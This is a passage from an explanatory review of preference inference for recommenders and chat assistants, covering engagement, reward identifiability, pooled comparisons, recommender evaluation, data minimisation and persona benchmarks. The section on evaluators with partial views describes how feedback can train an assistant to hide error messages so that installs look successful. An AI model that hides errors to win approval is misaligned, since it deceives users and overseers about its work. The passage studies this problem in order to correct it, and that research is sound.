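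The service in this model aims only to please its users, but it mistakenly treats a long session as a sign of satisfaction. That inference is reasonable for some content, and even moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose the clips that are harder to leave are also better, so that v rises steadily from 3 at p = 0 to 5 as p approaches 1, with q still 0.5. Joan's benefit then rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5 and falls after that. Engagement can also mislead when system 1 isn't involved, as when a long series of tutorials holds people's attention but a single short one would have served them better.

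To tell the cases apart, the service needs evidence other than session length. It could ask people after a session whether the time was well spent, and compare the answers for short and long sessions. In the example, if the clips interest Joan for longer, her average benefit keeps rising with session length, and an eleven-clip session is worth about 27. If the clips are just harder to stop watching, her benefit peaks at about three clips and is slightly negative by the eleventh. The service could also count how many people open the feed, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest moreish content. Or it could insert a suggested break, which gives system 2 a chance to decide. Viewers who are still interested will mostly carry on, and those who were only hooked will tend to leave.

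Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to data from real users, so it can't show how common regretted sessions are. Measuring this requires studies comparing what people do with what they say they want.

### Preferences and mistakes can explain the same behaviour

The model assumes that Joan's system 2 preferences are her true preferences. Someone else might hold that she truly loves the clips and that her regret the next morning is the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no record of behaviour can settle this kind of dispute without further assumptions.

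One way to model a person is as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation, and represents what the person wants. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

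Say Joan always picks the back-pain clips over a woodworking film. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| The clips | She picks whatever she wants most |
| The film | She picks whatever she wants least |
| Neither | She follows a fixed habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict perfectly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. They also draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

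Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the two of these that look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and by that measure the absurd explanations rank among the simpler ones. Given a program that describes Joan's behaviour, a programmer needs only a line or two more to specify that whatever she does scores 1 and that she maximises her score. Reversing an explanation takes only one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner, so a reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

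A realistic explanation is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference, and similar details for every other bias. This part of the case is argued, not proved, because nobody has formally defined a realistic explanation. But the result about opposites doesn't depend on this argument, and is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what someone wants.

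People nevertheless work out every day what their friends want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of them would be enough to infer the rest from data.

### Assumptions and data that narrow the possibilities

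The most common assumption, noisy rationality, is that people make mistakes but make serious ones less often. The Bradley–Terry formula is the version for two options. Under this assumption, mistakes are evidence of how strong a preference is. If Joan picks a thriller over a cookbook 88% of the time, the thriller is worth two points more to her. If she always picked it, her choices would show the order of her preferences but not their strength.

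*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about people who are still learning what suits them. If an observer assumes only that a person's average regret eventually falls to zero, her behaviour reveals her preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. If the observer also assumes noisy rationality, the paper bounds the error in the inferred rewards, and the bound depends on how often she has been in each situation.

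Noisy rationality fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If Joan stays up watching clips nine nights out of ten and regrets it every time, the formula implies that she values the clips about 2.2 points more than sleep. To deal with this, researchers have modelled particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which people give so much extra weight to the immediate future that their plans change as the moment approaches. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that several reward functions can still fit the same behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this is true of most behavioural models.

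Observing people in different circumstances can rule out some of the possible explanations for their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a proof that an observer can identify someone's rewards, up to a constant, by seeing them act in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. For example, a service could compare what Joan watches when the next clip starts automatically with what she watches when she has to press a button. The paper also describes a result showing that observing experts who plan over different horizons reveals both their rewards and how heavily they discount the future. These proofs still have to assume something about how people plan, because the data from both versions of the feed would also fit the assumption that Joan always picks what she wants least.

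*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model on examples of flawed behaviour for which the rewards are already known, so that nobody has to write down a theory of the flaws. A personalisation service using this method would first have to find out what a sample of users want, and then assume that other users make similar mistakes. The paper also cites a result showing that, when people choose from a continuous range of actions, arbitrarily small errors in such a theory can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

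False beliefs cause a similar problem. If Joan watches an exercise video because she wrongly thinks it will cure her back, a service might infer that she enjoys exercise videos. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that one method of learning from choices mixes up goals and beliefs in this way. In its example, the learned reward function gives a high score to moving left from the leftmost cell of a grid, a move that leads nowhere and that the person would dislike.

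### Comparisons pooled from people who differ

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes comparisons between two answers as containing the probability that people choose one over the other in a given context, whatever process produces their choices. If a chat assistant's provider pools comparisons from many people, that probability mixes their preferences.

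*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who they are, their mood, or the instructions they received. The paper proves that, with hidden context, standard training on comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other options.

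They give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users come from such families, that the assistant can offer three kinds of advice with the values below, and that everyone picks what they value more.

| Advice | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Borda count |
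|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay writing | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The grant advice has the highest average value but the lowest Borda count, because it wins only the 20% of comparisons that low-income users make. If those users valued it at 4 instead of 20, every comparison would have the same result, but its average value would fall to 1.6, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) found the same limit for direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate scoring model.

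The Borda count can also rank an answer above the one most users prefer. Suppose 60% of users like brief answers best, medium ones next and long ones least, while 40% like medium best, then long, then brief. Most users prefer brief answers to medium ones, but medium answers have a Borda count of 0.7 and brief ones 0.6. A provider that trained one model for everybody would therefore favour medium answers.

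Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a way to detect hidden context, by training a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had judged which answers were more helpful and others had judged which were less harmful. One version of the model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained on the helpfulness judgements alone, 77% when trained on the harmlessness judgements alone, and 53% when trained on both. The drop showed that some context was missing from the combined data, but did not identify that context.

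A personalised service can do better than this if it links each answer to the person who gave it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* found that even minimal information about the people making the comparisons can improve results substantially. But many users give feedback only once or twice. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one comparison between two options per user isn't enough to reveal what types of user exist, however many users there are.

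Suppose half of all users prefer short answers and half prefer long, detailed ones. For the first group, a short answer is worth 2, a medium one 0 and a long one −2, and for the second group these values are reversed. When the provider offers a short and a medium answer, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second pick the short one, so half of all users pick it. Every other pair also splits evenly overall, just as it would if no user cared about length.

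If the provider offers all three answers at once, the two populations choose differently. People who don't care about length pick each answer a third of the time. In the population with two opposed groups, the medium answer is chosen 12% of the time and the others 44% each. Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that choices among three or more options can identify the mix of types, provided that the options vary enough and that what people see doesn't depend on their type. The result assumes that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features.

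Knowing the mix of users also helps a provider judge individuals. If the provider knows that these two groups exist, it can infer that a user who picks the short answer over the medium one is 88% likely to be a brevity fan. In a population where nobody cares about length, it would learn nothing about her from the same pick.

A provider could also identify one person's weights from many varied two-way comparisons, but it would need at least as many comparisons as there are features, which is impractical when the model has many. Chidambaram and colleagues tested the three-way alternative on simulated users who each made a single choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposed personalities from 51.5% to 58.4% and from 55.0% to 58.4%, but lowered it slightly for the third, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Although three-way choices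 can identify the types in principle, accuracy remained well below the 71% to 77% reached by models trained with the true personality labels and much more data.

Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) show in *Identifying Behavioral Types* that an analyst who sees only overall choice shares can work out how common each type of person is only if each type can be matched to a different option that it might choose. A single question with two options therefore can't reveal how common three types are. They also show that observing the same people on several occasions can make more types identifiable.

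### What a 50/50 split can mean

Suppose a provider shows many people the same two answers and half of them pick each one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that would produce this result. People may all be answering at random, they may fall into two stable camps, or they may all have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. The provider should average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask a different question in the third.

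They represent a preference for one answer as +1, a preference for the other as −1 and no preference as 0. Three quantities then describe a question:

- μ is the average response, which is 0 for an even split.
- τ measures persistent disagreement. It is the variance, across people, of each person's own average response.
- α is the share of responses in which the person has no preference.

If the provider collects one forced choice per person without recording who gave it, the data determine only μ. α and τ can take any non-negative values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 1 if the choices split evenly, and anywhere from 0 to 0.84 if they split 70/30, which makes μ 0.4.

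The provider can recover the missing quantities by asking the same person the same question twice and adding a "no preference" option to the questionnaire.

| Situation | Two different people disagree | The same person disagrees with herself | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two stable camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

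A provider needs to both repeat questions and offer a "no preference" option to tell whether users fall into stable camps, answer at random, or choose only because they have to. Repeating questions identifies the stable camps and the option identifies the forced answers, but neither method alone can separate the remaining two cases.

Saravanan and colleagues also derive a simple rule for mixed cases:

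disagreement between different people − disagreement within the same person = τ/2.

If two answers are each +1 or −1, their product is −1 when they disagree, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2. The average product is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for the same person asked twice, because her stable taste affects both answers. The probability of disagreement is therefore τ/2 higher for two different people. For example, suppose 30 people in 100 always prefer the short answer, 30 always prefer the long one and 40 don't care. If the provider forces a choice, different people disagree 50% of the time. Only the 40 who don't care contradict themselves, and they do so half the time, so the overall rate of self-contradiction is 20%. The gap is 30 percentage points, so τ is 0.6.

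In simulations where all three situations produced the same forced choices, a rule that relied on those choices alone did about as well as guessing. Only combining repeated questions with a "no preference" option reliably led to the right response. The simulated people fitted the theory's assumptions, but real people may not. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent would look like a member of a group with stable preferences. Some people might choose "no preference" to save effort, which would make α too high.

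To keep costs down, providers can repeat questions for a small sample of users and ask everyone else once. They also need a training method that can use ties. *TODO*, a paper on training language models with three-way labels, extends the Bradley–Terry formula to include ties.

### When the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened

In all of these cases, the people making the choices could see what they were choosing between. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people can't see everything they are judging. For example, someone who asks an assistant to research a question may rate its answer without seeing the web pages it read. Even if the provider has a complete log of the assistant's work, the person's view is partial, so her feedback reflects only what she saw and what she guessed about the rest.

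Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares the expected values of the two outcomes under that belief. Suppose an assistant can install graphics software normally or with a command that hides error messages, and a successful installation produces the same log either way. If the evaluator thinks the two methods equally likely and her choices imply that this log is worth 5 on average, the provider can infer only that the two values average 5. She may value both at 5, or she may value the normal installation at −90 and the one with hidden errors at 100, which would make hiding errors the best policy. Her feedback would be identical in both cases, even though the provider can tell from its own records which method the assistant used.

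Their theorem describes exactly what remains ambiguous. Write G for the true value of each possible sequence of events and B for the table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each thing she might see. Her choices depend on G only through BG, the expected value of each observation. Another value function G̃ therefore fits her feedback equally well if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation, so that BG′ = 0. It must also be a sum of values for the individual steps in a sequence, because the theory assumes that all values add up in this way. In the installation example, G′ could add 95 to a success with hidden errors and subtract 95 from a normal one. If the only G′ that meets both conditions is zero, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant, which doesn't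 affect what the assistant should do.

An evaluator's choices can leave no ambiguity about values even when the evaluator misses a great deal. In another example, the assistant installs a software package, and a successful installation leaves no message in the log. An empty log could mean that the installation worked or that the assistant never tried it. The evaluator's choices would fail to reveal only one change in values, and that change can't be written as a sum over steps, so no ambiguity remains.

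Standard training ignores the evaluator's limited view and rewards whatever looks good to her. In the graphics example, an evaluator who isn't suspicious enough of an empty log will teach the assistant to hide errors. In the other example, one who is too suspicious will teach it to prove that it did the work with long logs that she doesn't want. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases, and standard training led to the wrong behaviour in all of them. A method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because the theory left the answer ambiguous.

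The corrected method requires knowing what the evaluator believes about the things she can't see, which varies from person to person. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but only for cases with no remaining ambiguity. Where ambiguity remains, more comparisons of the same kind won't remove it. The provider could instead show some evaluators the full record, or let them question the assistant about the parts they missed, though they would need some way to tell whether its answers were true.

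## Tests on recorded data with hidden answers

Researchers can test a model on real people by giving it part of each person's records and hiding the rest. The model predicts the hidden part, and the researchers compare its predictions with what those people did.

The result of the test depends heavily on which ratings are hidden. Suppose a film service hides a random fifth of the ratings given by users like Ben. About four in five of the hidden ratings will be for action films, so the test has the same bias as the log and would again favour the wrong model. Wang and colleagues point out that such a test puts too much weight on popular items and active users. A fair test needs ratings that Ben would not have given unprompted, so somebody has to pick films at random and get him to watch and rate them. Collecting such ratings is expensive, and few public datasets include them.

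### Three datasets with unusually complete answers

Researchers use three datasets most. The oldest comes from Marlin and Zemel's 2009 study of Yahoo! song ratings. Schnabel and colleagues published the second, a set of coat ratings, with their 2016 work on propensity weighting. The third, KuaiRec, comes from the logs of the short-video app Kuaishou. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) gives its dimensions.

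| Dataset | What the model learns from | Hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | Over 300,000 ratings of 1,000 songs, which 15,400 users chose for themselves | 5,400 users' ratings of 10 random songs each |
| Coat | 290 users' ratings of 24 coats each, which they chose from 300 | The same users' ratings of 16 random coats each |
| KuaiRec | About 1.15 million interactions between 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, or 1.5% of all possible pairs | A nearly complete table for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos |

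Ten songs out of a thousand reveal little about one listener, so the Yahoo! data are mainly useful for measuring average accuracy across many people. KuaiRec's test table covers about 4.7 million user-video pairs, which lets researchers check a model's whole ranking for one person. But people who have watched almost all of 3,327 videos are probably unlike most of the app's users.

The hidden answers in all three datasets are still records of behaviour, and a viewing log may not reflect a user's opinion as closely as a star rating does. If KuaiRec had included Joan's eleven clips about back pain, it would have recorded her viewing but not her regret.

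### Gains from propensity weighting

Wang and colleagues ran three kinds of matrix factorisation on the Yahoo! and Coat data, each with and without propensity weights. The table gives the results for users whose self-chosen ratings the models were trained on. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings. The ranking score is 1 if the model puts a user's test items in the right order, and mistakes near the top of the list lower it the most.

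| Dataset and model | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted | Ranking, unweighted | Ranking, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!, standard | 1.963 | 1.893 | 0.772 | 0.791 |
| Yahoo!, Poisson | 1.539 | 1.513 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| Yahoo!, low-weight zeros | 2.047 | 1.845 | 0.820 | 0.804 |
| Coat, standard | 1.422 | 1.358 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| Coat, Poisson | 1.657 | 1.631 | 0.713 | 0.693 |
| Coat, low-weight zeros | 1.658 | 1.612 | 0.738 | 0.681 |

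Weighting reduced the squared error every time, by between 1.6% and 9.9%. Even the largest reduction lowered the error in stars (the square root) only from about 1.43 to 1.36, so the model was still typically more than a star out on songs people hadn't chosen.

The order of the items got worse in three of the six comparisons. For a service that shows people a short list, it is mostly the order that matters. Predictions can move closer to the true ratings and still put the items in the wrong order. Suppose Ben would give one song one star and another two. Predictions of three and four stars have a squared error of 4 per song but rank the songs correctly, while predictions of two and one have a squared error of 1 per song but rank them backwards.

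The results were more mixed for new users, whose tastes the models had to estimate from a few ratings. Weighting increased the error in two of six comparisons and worsened the ranking in three.

These results may understate how well good weights can work, because Wang and colleagues assumed their propensities instead of estimating them. They assumed that four-star and five-star ratings were equally likely to appear in the data, and that each star below four made a rating four times less likely to appear. This made a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four-star one, and they used the same ratios for coats and songs. Their own deconfounded method beat the weighted models on ranking in all six comparisons and on error in five, but they had designed both the method and the test.

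Research from 2025 and 2026 does not settle whether the gains from weighting hold up. Most of the newer comparisons come from researchers introducing another correction, who therefore have a reason to look for weaknesses in the old ones. These comparisons still give some idea of where the weaknesses are.

One difficulty is getting good propensities. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) compares 19 weighting and doubly robust methods without letting any of them use the randomly chosen ratings to estimate propensities. This restriction is realistic because most providers have no such ratings. But estimates from the ordinary log can be poor. Kweon and Yu found that existing methods produced badly calibrated propensities on the Yahoo! data. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*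 (2026) tries to make weighting more robust by blending each individual propensity with an estimate for the whole collection, and reports substantial gains over earlier corrections on six datasets.

A correction may also improve predictions for random items at the expense of the items people would choose anyway, so *ConAlign* (2026) scores each method on both kinds of test data. Random coats are the right test of what someone thinks of coats in general, but most people don't shop by looking at random coats, and a shop could reasonably care more about the ones its customers would pick.

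An uncorrected model can also rank items fairly well but miss most of the good matches. In *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025), a model trained only on ratings of coats that users had chosen themselves had an AUC of 0.791 on the random coats, which means it ranked a coat that counted as a good match above one that didn't about 79% of the time. About two-thirds of the coats it picked out as good matches were correct, but it missed 78% of the actual good matches.

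Weighting probably makes predicted ratings a little more accurate on average when the propensities are reasonable. The evidence that it improves recommendations is much weaker.

### Shortening people's histories

Other researchers have asked how much of a person's history a model needs, partly because European data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose.

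Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, used film ratings from about 2,500 people, each of whom had rated at least 45 films. They gave the models the full histories of 70% of these people. For everyone else, they set aside 30% of the ratings as a test and let the models see only a few of the rest. The two models were matrix factorisation and nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours predicts a person's rating from those of the 30 most similar people who rated the same film. The table gives the error in stars (the square root of the average squared error) when the researchers picked the visible ratings at random.

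| Ratings visible per person | Average share withheld | Nearest neighbours | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All available | None | 0.915 | 0.818 |

Withholding 79% of a person's history increased the error by only 0.048 stars for nearest neighbours and 0.010 stars for matrix factorisation. The ranking score for matrix factorisation was 0.793 with either the full history or a single rating, so the order of its recommendations in this test probably depended much more on what people like in general than on that person's own ratings.

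There are three reasons not to conclude that most personal data are useless. Ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 made up 61% of the total, so a model that predicts a rating in that range will rarely be far off. The models also had the complete histories of most other users, which a service would not have if it shortened everyone's. And a random sample of someone's ratings has roughly the same mix of genres and scores as the full set.

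Biega and colleagues also tested matrix factorisation on people's favourite and least favourite films instead of a random selection. Its error was 0.886 when it saw only a person's single favourite film. With the 15 favourites, the error rose to 0.999, far higher than with 15 random films or even one. With the 15 least favourite films, it was 1.036. The researchers suggest that ratings from one end of a person's taste bias the model, and that adding more of them increases the bias.

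People who withhold data from a service are unlikely to do it at random either. If the video feed deleted a random four-fifths of Joan's history, back pain would still make up about the same share of what was left. But if Joan herself deleted the clips that embarrassed or worried her, back pain would disappear from it. The feed might then recommend better or worse videos, but we can't tell which from an experiment that deletes data at random.

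The averages also hid large differences between people. When the models had less data, predictions got much worse for some users and barely changed for others. Biega and colleagues tried to explain the losses using six characteristics, including how many films a person had rated, how popular the films were and how similar the person was to others. For nearest neighbours, these explained at most about 10% of the variation, so it would be hard for a service to predict which users it could collect less data from without making their predictions much worse. Losses varied most among people with few ratings, and tended to be larger for people whose predictions had initially been most accurate. The low starting error means that the model had been serving this second group well, although Biega and colleagues describe them as underserved.

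In those experiments the models had less data about some users. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, instead varied how much data a service collects from everyone. Prediction error often follows a power law,

error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*),

where *n* is the number of ratings and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.1, each doubling of the data would cut the error by about 7%, however much data the service already had. Shanmugam and colleagues found that a single curve of this kind overestimates the value of further data, because the benefit eventually fades. They fitted three curves in sequence, for a small dataset, a growing one and one with diminishing returns, and told the service to stop collecting when the predicted benefit of another rating fell below a threshold. With one threshold on a set of ratings of local businesses,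 it stopped after about two-fifths of the available data, close to where it would have stopped with perfect hindsight.

In each of four datasets, about 20% of users departed from the overall curve and got worse predictions as the service collected more data. This can happen if the new ratings come from people with different tastes, or if a user's own new ratings are unrepresentative. Shanmugam and colleagues also point to noise, since they had few test ratings for each person. The larger of their two film datasets had about 30 per person on average, few enough for some people's scores to fall by chance. The true share of users who were worse off is therefore probably below 20%, but the study doesn't show by how much.

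A service could try to collect less data by asking only for the ratings it is least sure about. Shanmugam and colleagues tested two such strategies and found that they collected a great deal of data from a few users. The strategies also worked less well when the initial data left out some users or items, as happens whenever a service has new customers. The researchers recommend collecting data at random instead.

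Both of these studies used the same limit for everyone, either on the number of ratings or on the benefit of another one. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, instead fixed the quality of each person's recommendations and looked for the smallest history that would preserve it. They used yes-or-no records, such as whether someone had liked a film or played a song, from three large public datasets. Both of their models, ItemKNN and EASE, score an item by how closely it is related to the items in a person's history. ItemKNN is simple and well established, and EASE is more accurate. The table shows the smallest share of people's histories that any tested method kept.

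| Model | Dataset | Share kept, for 98% of the original quality | Share kept, for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | Netflix | 49.3% | 98.5% |
| EASE | MovieLens | 60.8% | 98.7% |
| EASE | Million Song | 67.3% | 97.8% |
| ItemKNN | Netflix | 27.0% | 92.5% |
| ItemKNN | MovieLens | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| ItemKNN | Million Song | 49.1% | 88.2% |

Leysen and colleagues could delete between a third and five-sixths of the data, depending on the model and the dataset, if they accepted a 2% loss in quality, but had to keep nearly all of it to avoid any loss. This is partly because, when deciding what to delete, they treated the model's own list, based on the full history, as the correct answer. Preserving 100% therefore required a practically unchanged list, although someone might be just as happy with a slightly different one. The researchers also checked the 98% results against real choices that they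 had hidden from the model. In that check, the method that deleted most for EASE on Netflix kept 98.2% of the original ranking score.

A provider that wanted to hold less data could switch from ItemKNN to EASE, delete about half of each user's history and still make better recommendations than before. On Netflix, EASE had a ranking score of 0.382 with full histories and 0.375 with about half of each, while ItemKNN scored 0.324 with full histories. So EASE isn't necessarily the worse choice for privacy, even though it needed more data than ItemKNN to stay within 2% of its best score.

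Leysen and colleagues found that they could usually delete a larger share of a long history than of a short one, presumably because long histories are more repetitive. The share still varied widely among people with histories of the same length, and the researchers suspect that unusual or varied tastes take more data to describe. The best method for EASE on Netflix ran the model about 6,300 times to find out what could be deleted for one person, and it needed the full history to start with. A provider could therefore use it to delete data already collected, but not to decide what to avoid collecting.

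### Estimating what people do on rival sites

In all the tests so far, researchers could check predictions against the hidden answers. What people do on other services is harder to study because another company holds the records. In *Learning to Infer Unobserved Behaviors*, Sinha, Anand and colleagues (2023) tried to use one shop's log alone to estimate how many of a person's visits went to rival sites. Their data covered 1,750 users of an online electronics and entertainment shop over four months.

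They adapted Chen and Steckel's model, which estimated share of wallet from credit-card purchases. It has two parts. The first describes the time between one visit and the next, counting visits to all sites. The second describes how people move between sites. Suppose that after visiting this shop a user returns to it for her next visit 40% of the time, and that after visiting a rival she comes here 20% of the time. In the long run, the shop then gets 0.2 / (1 + 0.2 − 0.4) = 25% of her visits. The two parts are connected by a simple formula:

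average gap between visits here = average gap between all visits / this shop's share.

If she visits some electronics site every five days and the shop gets a quarter of those visits, she will appear in its log every 20 days on average. She would appear just as often if she visited one every ten days and chose this shop half the time. As with the card purchases, only the pattern of short and long gaps can distinguish the two cases.

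Most users visit too rarely for a shop to estimate all this separately for each of them. Sinha and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayes method, which estimates the habits of individuals and of the whole group together. As a user makes more visits, the method relies more on that user's own record and less on what is typical of people with similar loyalty status, offers and purchases.

The researchers had no data from rival sites to check the estimates against, so they randomly deleted between 55% and 75% of each user's visits to the shop and treated the deleted visits as visits to rivals. This made the shop's "true" share between 25% and 45% for every user, and the model had to estimate it from the remaining visits.

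Sinha and colleagues tried eight versions of the model on 487 users, with different assumptions about timing, different fitting methods, and with or without knowledge of the shop's average share. The typical error ranged from 0.047 to 0.206. They consider this good support for their approach, but simply guessing 35% for everyone gives an error of about 0.06, which is almost as good as the best version and better than the other seven. A shop could run the same test on its own log and choose the version that best recovers randomly deleted visits, but that version may not be best at recovering real visits to rivals, because people have reasons for going to a rival, such as a lower price or a product that this shop doesn't stock, and may go there only for some kinds of product.

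### Treating a missing purchase as a dislike

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, interpreted gaps in a shop's log in almost the opposite way. They used 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of an online drinks retailer in Taiwan, from 2021 to 2024. They grouped the wines by region, grape and price, and assumed that a customer who had bought one type and not another preferred the first. Someone who bought Bordeaux from this retailer and Burgundy only from a local merchant would therefore count as preferring Bordeaux. Customers averaged only 2.65 orders a year, so many may well have bought wine elsewhere.

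The study corrects for exposure by giving more weight to comparisons between wines that customers seldom come across. But it estimates exposure from purchases, counting a pair of wines as observed only if the customer bought exactly one of the two. Suppose every customer saw every wine and had a 10% chance of buying each one, independently of the others. A customer would buy exactly one of a pair 18% of the time, and the formula would put each wine's chance of being seen at only 42% instead of 100%. The correction therefore can't fully separate wines that people didn't notice from wines they noticed and didn't buy. It also gives a wine the same exposure for every customer and doesn't account for purchases from other shops.

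Chen and colleagues' model made somewhat better wine recommendations than a list of bestsellers. The researchers hid one randomly chosen day's transactions from each week, then had the model recommend ten types of wine that each customer hadn't bought in the remaining data. On average, the ten included 9.1% of the new types that the customer bought on the hidden days, compared with 7.6% for the ten most popular types. That is about 30 correct recommendations per 100 customers for the model and about 25 for the bestseller list. When the researchers used only the wines' attributes, or only what similar customers bought, the recommendations included less than 4% of the new types.

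This was easier than predicting future purchases, because the hidden days were scattered over four years and the model could learn from what customers bought after them. The test also couldn't measure how often the model wrongly ranked a wine low because the customer bought it elsewhere, since it counted only the same retailer's sales. If the model had ranked Burgundy low for the customer who bought it from her local merchant, the hidden transactions would have contained no Burgundy either, and the test would have scored the model as correct.

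## Tests of language models on invented users

In the wine study, nobody could check whether the model had misjudged a customer who bought her Burgundy elsewhere. Researchers who test chat assistants often avoid this problem by inventing users. They write a persona with a list of preferences, have a language model generate conversations that hint at those preferences, and check whether the model under test infers and uses them.

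Researchers know what an invented user prefers because they wrote the preferences themselves. If Joan were one of these personas, her file would list Norwegian poetry even though no shop had ever shown her any. Researchers can also hint at the same preference strongly in one conversation and faintly in another, which they can't do with a real person's past. But invented users may not behave like real ones, and a language model, called an LLM judge, usually scores the answers instead of a person.

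### PersonaMem-v2

In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write 1,000 personas with more than 20,000 preferences. Some fit a stereotype of the persona, some contradict one, and others are neutral or concern health. GPT-5 turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns, usually about some other task, such as translating a message. Most of the preferences are never stated outright. The researchers joined the conversations into histories of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 128,000-token version adds conversations about coding and mathematics that contain no information about the user's preferences.

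*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives an example based on this dataset. A user with a mild pollen allergy asks the assistant to polish an email in which she mentions sneezing often and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park. Later she asks for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic. A good answer takes the allergy into account, although she has never said she has one.

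In PersonaMem-v2, the model either writes an answer or picks one of four reasonable options, only one of which suits the user. Jiang and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the history, and questions where a wrong option also matched the user's preference. About 30% of the generated questions passed all the checks, leaving 5,000 for the test.

| Model | Date of result | Accuracy, 32,000 tokens | Accuracy, 128,000 tokens |
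|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | December 2025 | 45.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | December 2025 | 48.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | December 2025 | Not given | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to keep a short memory | December 2025 | 55.2% | Not given |
| Qwen3-4B with a latent graph memory | September 2026 | 62.9% | 51.9% |

Guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right. Removing the irrelevant conversations made little difference, so the length of the history probably isn't the main obstacle.

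Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to read a history in chunks and rewrite a summary of at most 2,048 tokens after each chunk. They rewarded it when the final summary led to a good answer. The trained model beat GPT-5, but its training questions came from the same pipeline as the test, so it may partly have learned how GPT-5 hides clues.

The newest result comes from Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. Their system stores past interactions as vectors and links them differently for each question. They report a gain of 7.7 points over the earlier memory system, but they compared their system's score on free answers with the earlier system's multiple-choice score of 55.2%. The earlier system scored 60.7% on free answers, so the real gain is probably closer to two points.

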